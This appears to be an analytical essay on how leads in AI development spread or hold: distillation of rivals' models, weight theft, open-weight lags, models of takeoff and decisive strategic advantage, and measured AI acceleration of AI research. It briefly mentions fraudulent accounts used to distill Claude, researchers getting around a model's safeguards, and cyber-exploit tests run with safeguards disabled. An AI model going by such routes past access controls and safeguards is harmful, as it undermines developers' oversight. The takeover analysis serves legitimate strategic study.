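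Leading companies now publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, a decision the company attributed partly to competition.

Staff who change employers take their tacit knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from going wrong. In the best-known case, Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Anthropic released a competing model, Claude, in March 2023. The founders couldn't take OpenAI's models or computers, so they had to raise money for new ones.

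An established company that has fallen behind can also catch up by hiring from its rivals. Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI and other rivals in 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with 158 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month earlier. But Meta could also spend far more on chips than most companies that fall behind, so the new staff were probably only part of the reason for its recovery.

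Hiring may help the leaders more than the followers. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

A rival can sometimes reproduce a result with little more than the knowledge that someone has achieved it. Several runners broke the four-minute mile soon after Roger Bannister showed that it was possible. In AI, DeepMind made little information public about AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but a small academic team came close to matching it within seven months of its release.

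The most famous example in language models is DeepSeek's response to OpenAI's o1. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, but it hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, just over four months later, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

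*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test made up of unusual machine-learning problems. It describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that R1 did not fully catch up with the best closed models. Four months was still quick, as open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on the same test.

It is also unclear how independent DeepSeek's work was. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that its web training data would have included some AI-written text.

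A rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need to do research. The imitators in Mansfield's studies likewise saved only part of the inventor's time and money.

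### Training on a rival's answers

*Distillation* is training one AI model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can also do it with a competitor's model by sending it many questions and collecting the answers.

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a report on Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example of this practice from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples. Chinese companies have since developed software to automate the process.

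The student usually ends up weaker than its teacher, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Epoch AI says a model generally needs its own trial-and-error training to reason well about many kinds of task, so the follower still has to build the training tasks and pay for the computing.

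In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gain access. It based its attributions on technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it campaigns for limits on chip exports and used the case to argue for them, but few others can see its traffic.

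A leader may have little time before copying starts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June, describing the campaign as the largest it knew of. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry used distillation and that the accusation was meant to hold back Chinese competitors.

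The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said was behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3, but he published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Moonshot denied the charge and attributed K3's performance to changes in the model's basic architecture, according to The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*, a Russian-language article that draws on Reuters. China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers were also sceptical, citing the lack of evidence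 and K3's technical innovations.

Kratsios objected to covert copying from competitors, but he described "legitimate" distillation as vital to open innovation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on 8 September, and that OpenAI later accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Even if all these accusations are true, they don't show how much the followers gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes this point about both the advisory and Anthropic's figures.

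Some indirect evidence suggests that the gains from distillation are large. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distill R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation makes up for a large part of a tenfold shortage of computing power, but probably not all of it. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result.

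Tests of Kimi K3 suggest that distillation may fail to transfer some capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. They turned off the American models' safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 76% for the leading American models and 32% for K3. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none.

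The Decoder suggests that Moonshot could not have distilled this skill because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's public answers contain few examples of it. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled Fable, since a company that had concentrated on other skills would show the same weakness. If the explanation is right, a leader can sell a model and still keep some of its abilities from being copied.

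### Models that anyone can download

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. Other companies can use it without paying for the original training, but they don't necessarily get the training data or the skill needed to make the next version.

To make the small versions of R1, DeepSeek started from Qwen models that Alibaba had already trained and released, and added some of R1's reasoning ability by distillation. It released the results, so other developers could build on the work of both companies.

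A developer can't take back a model once others have copied it. But developers choose which models' weights to release, and they have usually kept the strongest models closed. Companies also change their release policies. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open models were the way forward, yet Meta later released Muse Spark as a closed model. The Chinese company Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1.

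### Stolen code and weights

Capability can also spread through theft. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files would have helped someone build similar computers, but they didn't include a trained model.

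Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. This is the best-known leak of model weights, and it gave anyone who downloaded them the same models that Meta's researchers had.

Stolen weights give a rival only the model that existed on the day of the theft. To keep up, the rival would have to steal again or learn to make its own improvements. Stolen training code might therefore be more useful in the long run, if the rival had people who understood it.

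The risk of theft depends on who is trying to steal the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND divided possible thieves into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states pursuing a top priority. They thought developers could not yet protect weights against the last class and would probably need government help to do so. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically.

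AI may make theft easier. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts in the joint tests, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and an AI developer's systems should be much harder to break into. The leader might also have the best AI for finding weaknesses in its own security.

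### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. Scores on its index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons.

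That is a lenient standard. If the open model must have the higher best-estimate score, the average lag rises to six months. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure, since it equals six or seven months of progress at the index's recent pace.

In July, AISI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests.

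CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models.

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models on many tests combined, 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| The same comparison, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
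| Chinese and American models on many tests combined, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models on cyber tasks, open models from January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| The same comparison, open models from mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which rates GLM-5.3 as level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so we can't tell from the figures whether the gap had widened again since July.

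All these lags are between groups of developers. A project could be far ahead of every open-weight model but barely ahead of its closest rival. By Epoch AI's count, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI also finds that every model to lead its index since 2023 has been American.

Seven weeks is too short for a rival to see a new model, copy it and train a replacement. The companies that took the lead must already have been developing their own models, much as the United States already had a rocket programme when Sputnik was launched. The turnover in the lead therefore shows that several projects are close together, but it is weak evidence that knowledge passes between them quickly.

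### Why the public gap may be wrong

Some of the errors make followers look closer than they are. Followers may tune their models to well-known tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

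Other errors instead make models look weaker than they are. People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions may perform worse than the originals. AISI also made no special effort to get the best results from the open models it tested, so it probably underrated them slightly.

The definition of a lag also matters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap, which Epoch and AISI measured, is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability.

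In June 2026, open models could easily have been further behind the best closed models than the measured lag suggested. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the best closed model had already reached 60. If those nine points took more than 3.4 months to gain, GLM-5.2 was further behind than it looked. AISI similarly warns that the lag it measured in GLM-5.2 does not predict how soon open models will repeat the jumps in cyber ability made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had seen.

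Public scores also leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber functions. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and warned that some could contain errors. Competitors could read the manuscripts but couldn't query or distill the model.

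Governments sometimes cause the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

Leaders and followers both hold models back before release, so the true gap between them is larger than the public one only if the leader waits longer than its rivals. If two companies each test their models privately for two months, the two gaps are the same, and if the rivals wait longer, the true gap is smaller. Outsiders rarely know who waits longer. At present, a leader also has a strong reason not to wait long, because it needs revenue to pay for the next model.

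### Chips as a limit on copying

A follower's supply of chips limits how much it can test ideas from the leader's papers, train on distilled answers and run the finished model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest influence on who can compete for the lead.

The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China partly for this reason, but some Chinese companies still gain access to them. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with GB300 chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to Chinese companies. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the US Commerce Department was formally investigating. According to NDTV, Washington announced in November that it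 would tighten the restrictions further. Chinese companies can also use domestic suppliers, and Z.ai has a data centre that runs only Chinese chips.

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production will keep computing power scarce in China. It is less sure about the longer term. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening.

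Chips could matter even more once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. A rival that stole the leader's best model but had a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed.

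## What happens to a lead when everyone speeds up

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, and the leading companies are even closer to each other. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, all these developers may speed up. A gap of a few months could then contain far more progress than it does today, or the followers could close it in days. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that the leader's advantage would grow. He later found a mistake in his argument, and correcting it makes it much clearer what determines whether the advantage grows.

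### Leading without outproducing the rest of the world

Critics of the idea that one project could pull decisively ahead often say that the leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. In Grace's reading group, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Kokotajlo built a simple model in which a project can get ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined.

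In the model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use its own ideas and any that others publish, but not those its rivals hoard.

Suppose ten projects each publish half of what they find. The leader finds 12 ideas a year and the other nine find 10 each. Together they publish 51 ideas, which everyone can use. The leader also keeps 6 to itself, so it gains 57 usable ideas a year, while each rival keeps 5 and gains 56. The leader moves ahead of every rival even though the rivals together find 90 ideas to its 12, because no single rival can use all 90.

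The rivals could change this by pooling the ideas they keep to themselves, which would give them 96 usable ideas a year. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would count as another project. His conclusion still holds on that definition, but control by a broad coalition is a very different outcome from control by one company.

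This first version of the model keeps each project's rate of discovery fixed. In an intelligence explosion, ideas help to find more ideas, so Kokotajlo expected the gap to widen much faster. He imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff, backed by huge investments or government funding. They would go on using public research but stop contributing to it. Spies, leaks and sales might cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months. By then, he wrote, six months would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That would require progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in that period. At the speedup of 10 to 100 times in Christiano's slogan, six months would equal 5 to 50 years.

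Hanson had raised a difficulty with this kind of argument in 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's book on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Better software makes it easier to write still better software, but if this helps everyone else nearly as much as it helps the leader, it adds little to the leader's advantage. The invented example above has the same weakness. After a year the leader is ahead by one idea, and a rival that gains 56 ideas a year would find another in less than a week.

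### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo mistakenly treated two kinds of lead as the same. A *lead in ideas* is the number of useful discoveries the leader has that a rival lacks. A *lead in time* is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current position. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that a lead in time shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up.

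Suppose a leader is 30 ideas ahead and every project gains 10 ideas a year. The leader is then three years ahead. If every project instead gains 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader only 0.3 years ahead, or less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to be 300 ideas ahead.

Whether the leader can build up those extra ideas depends on where its progress comes from. If projects share nothing and each one's speed depends only on the ideas it already has, a follower passes through the same stages as the leader, a fixed time later. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. In this case the leading project stays three years ahead, and its lead does rise to 300 ideas.

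A commenter asked what would happen if ideas became harder to find as a field advanced. The lead in time would stay constant, because the follower would meet the same difficulties later. The lead in ideas would widen only if progress kept accelerating, and it would narrow if progress slowed. This assumes the two projects are equally well equipped at each stage. A follower with better chips than the leader had at the same stage will get through it faster and catch up a little.

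Real projects also learn from outsiders. Kokotajlo considered a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public discoveries, which its rivals can use too. In the car analogy, a strong wind now pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The lead car pulls slightly farther ahead in distance, but the second car trails it by much less time.

We can extend his example to other shares. Let *p* be the share of a project's new ideas that it finds itself, and suppose everyone's pace rises by a factor of *X*. If *p* stays the same and a project's own discoveries are proportional to the ideas it can use, its lead in ideas grows by a factor of *X* to the power *p*. Its lead in time is its new lead in ideas divided by the new pace. The table shows this for a leader that starts 30 ideas, or three years, ahead when the pace rises from 10 to 100 ideas a year. The figures are approximate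 and assume that the lead is small compared with the projects' total stock of ideas.

| Share of new ideas found in-house | Lead in ideas afterwards | Lead in time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0.3 years |
| 10% | 38 | 0.4 years |
| 30% | 60 | 0.6 years |
| 50% | 95 | 0.95 years |
| 100% | 300 | 3 years |

Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of the world's progress, staying three years ahead during a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century. One commenter thought this changed only the timings, not the main claim. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage, but said his argument for this now supported nearly the opposite conclusion.

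He made one large exception, for a single company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He thought that share would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. This is his judgement and doesn't follow from the model. In the table, a leader that finds 30% of its new ideas itself loses four-fifths of its lead, measured in time.

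But a company that does 30% of the world's research might produce more than 30% of the ideas it can use, because its rivals keep ideas secret too. If the others publish half of their 70%, the company has 35 outside ideas for every 30 of its own, so 46% of the ideas it can use are its own. That share could rise further if companies published less as the stakes grew.

### When rivals copy after a delay

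The model treats an idea as either public or hoarded, but most secrets eventually get out. Another simple case is one in which rivals copy everything the leader does after a fixed delay. The leader's advantage then depends on how many times its capability doubles during the delay:

advantage = 2 to the power (delay ÷ doubling time)

Early in 2026, Epoch AI measured an average lag of about four months between open and closed models. With that lag, the advantage grows as follows.

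| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 4-month delay | Delay that would keep the advantage at 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 4 months |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 1 month |
| 1 month | 16 times | 10 days |

The formula applies to whatever quantity is doubling. If that quantity is the amount of research an AI system can do on one chip, a 16-fold advantage is equivalent to having 16 times as many chips.

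The last column shows why it matters whether copying speeds up too. In 2021 Kokotajlo still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research, which would help the leader, but he no longer knew whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead as measured in time. He was comfortable predicting only that a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

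Copying also takes time after rivals learn the secret. Bostrom thought that a project closely monitoring the leader might still need months to change its approach. A participant in Grace's reading group objected that a rival with access to the leader's code could just run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might suit different computers from the rival's. AI advisers might help the rival accept this sooner, and AI might also speed up adapting the code, but a rival that needed to buy new computers would still have to wait for them.

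### Which kind of lead gives power

Another commenter on the 2021 review asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". He had assumed that power comes from a lead in time, but also that the necessary lead gets shorter as technology speeds up. He thought there was probably a better model based on ideas. He said it would help to have data on whether the necessary lead, measured in years, had shrunk as the world produced more ideas per year.

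Together, his two assumptions make the argument depend on ideas again. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead in time that a project needs, whatever its size, falls to a tenth. A leader that finds 30% of its own ideas keeps a fifth of its lead in time, so it ends up twice as close to the lead it needs. That would be valuable to a project that was already halfway there, but most projects today are probably much further away.

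The answer may also differ from one use of AI to another. In hacking, the side with the better system could win within hours, so a lead of a few weeks might be enough. Weapons and robots take time to build, even from excellent designs. If the leader needed a year to build them and its rivals had equally good designs within four months, its lead in design would not protect it for long enough.

A commenter distinguished a broad advantage, spread over many capabilities, from a tall one, an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. Projects that pursue different capabilities will each make quick early gains in their own area, so a project could be far ahead in the capability that mattered most while trailing on an overall index.

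### Lag and length of takeoff

Bostrom reached his view by comparing the gap between projects with the length of the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts three weeks and the next project is three months behind, the leader finishes before its rival begins. If it lasts three years, both projects are in takeoff for most of that time. Even then, if growth accelerates, the same three-month lead could leave the rival far behind in capability by the end.

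Bostrom expected a short takeoff because he thought an AI's progress depends on the effort and skill going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, another post in the same reading group, explains that he expected the effort to grow quickly after a "crossover" point, when the AI itself supplies most of it. He also thought the difficulty would probably fall.

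Before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from outside the project. Grace noted that the rest of the world should then be improving at a similar speed. This is the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison, so the leader can't extend its lead much during that period. After the crossover, the project depends mostly on itself, and its lead in time should become more stable.

Bostrom's graph shows one project rising past two flat lines that represent a typical human and the whole of humanity at today's level. Hanson objected to the flat lines, which he took to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools hardly improve in the meantime. That makes sense for a takeoff of a few days. In one lasting a year or two, other AI projects would improve too, and the leader would have to beat them rather than today's world.

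*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues more broadly that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular, because they are plausible only if we already assume that the takeoff, or some important part of it, is fast. If we accept this criticism, comparing the lag with the takeoff's duration is still useful, but we can't use the comparison to work out how long the takeoff will be.

### Two forecasts of faster research

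Kokotajlo returned to these questions in *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. *AI 2027* expresses the speedup from AI as a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much research progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

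In the scenario, a Chinese competitor steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays only months behind, much as in the fixed-delay case. With a multiplier of 10, a two-month lead contains as much research progress as 20 months without AI. But two months is still a short time to check whether an AI is safe, and OpenBrain is reluctant to pause for fear of being overtaken.

Researchers at Forethought have studied what they call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms while the supply of chips stays about the same. Their analysis depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and tails off if it is below 1, a threshold similar to the one in Shulman's equation for emulated researchers. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes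 the same condition as a contest between diminishing returns, which slow growth, and self-improvement, which speeds it up.

The value of *r* also determines how much a steady lead in time matters. Suppose two projects have equal numbers of chips and learn nothing from each other, so the leader stays the same number of months ahead. The leader's software becomes a growing multiple of its rival's if *r* is above 1, but the multiple shrinks if *r* is below 1.

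In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. At the first speed, a rival four months behind would be missing about a year's worth of progress at the recent rate. The estimates are of how fast software would improve, and they would apply equally to one project or to ten.

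Both forecasts assume that progress can speed up greatly without a matching increase in chips for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* shows how much this assumption could matter. It estimates that AI made engineers at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast, but made AI progress as a whole only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the research staff's work, and better algorithms require computing power for experiments as well as staff. Better algorithms also account for only perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress, since companies also spend more on training and data.

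### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from inside the companies, which report most of it themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the figure is based on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" is AL4, meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborates or leads in more than 90% of the work, and Anthropic found no area where it had reached AL5.

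Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI work carries risks. The 26% figure measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast research goes. If the tasks Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks could raise that number, and bad AI work that people have to redo could lower it.

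Staff surveys have not settled how much AI speeds up research. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. It found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of problems with its sample size, the detail of its questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also thought Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

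Measuring productivity by code output has similar problems. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to use an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output to estimate how much more productive its researchers had become. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half was a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double the researcher's code output. An eightfold rise suggests that either the bottleneck is loose or much of the extra code is worth less.

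In June, Anthropic published a longer argument that AI was speeding up its own development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* criticised it for not separating the effect of AI help from the effects of more computing power, more data and human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system that improves itself.

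METR got closer to separating these effects in a report published on 5 November 2026, after about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the report as saying that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

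METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

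METR's twofold figure is higher than Anthropic's published estimates. The system card for Opus 5.5, a technical document about the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the report showed that Anthropic had already passed the level its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

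The report has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion.

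Tests outside the companies have found smaller contributions from AI working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a late, highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000 improving it, but they contributed little. In the human contest, a 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in labour.

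*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the lower branches. If AI research tools work this way, they may help followers more than leaders. The leader has already picked its low apples by hand, while a follower can use the same robot to pick its own quickly. The leader would keep its advantage only on the higher branches, where picking still depends on people.

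Cunningham has since worked on more general models. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) introduces a paper he wrote with a METR colleague and seven other economists on how AI may accelerate AI research. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* concludes that empirical evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but that people understand much less about how far automation will accelerate AI capabilities.

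### Whether the speed-up belongs to one company

If Anthropic and all its competitors doubled their pace of progress, a four-month lag would amount to eight months of progress at the old rate. If only Anthropic doubled its pace, it would gain on them each year by a year of progress at the old rate.

METR's report covers only Anthropic, so it can't show which of these is happening, but other companies are using AI heavily too. Tom's Hardware reports that AI wrote 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving it. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These are also the companies' own figures, and they measure how much AI the companies use, not how much it speeds up their research.

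A company's AI may speed up its rivals' research as well as its own. *My picture of the present in AI* considers Google DeepMind's models worse at coding and research, and guesses that DeepMind gets a much smaller speed-up from them. However, DeepMind's staff may also be using Anthropic's models under a deal for computing power, according to the same paper.

Unreleased models make the comparison harder. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models included. No outside group has published a comparable study of another company.

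Anthropic's reasons for censoring METR's report suggest that it thinks competitors could still learn something. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. In Kokotajlo's model, these details would be the most valuable kind of hoarded idea, because they raise the rate at which a project finds new ones.

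## Whether a leader can afford to keep its advances to itself

A project that keeps its discoveries secret gives up the money it could earn by selling them. When Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leader could keep its advances secret for years, Christiano replied in the comments that the lost income would make the leader fall behind. Language models earned very little at the time. Anthropic has since published detailed accounts, so we can check how much one leading developer depends on its customers.

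### Sell or fall behind

Christiano reasoned from ordinary companies, which charge others to use their technology and spend the money on developing more. He argued that a leading project that refused to sell would have less to spend than its competitors, so it would buy fewer computers and fall further and further behind. He added that if a project's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this because he expected competitors to copy the products, however good they were, or governments to tax or nationalise the company first.

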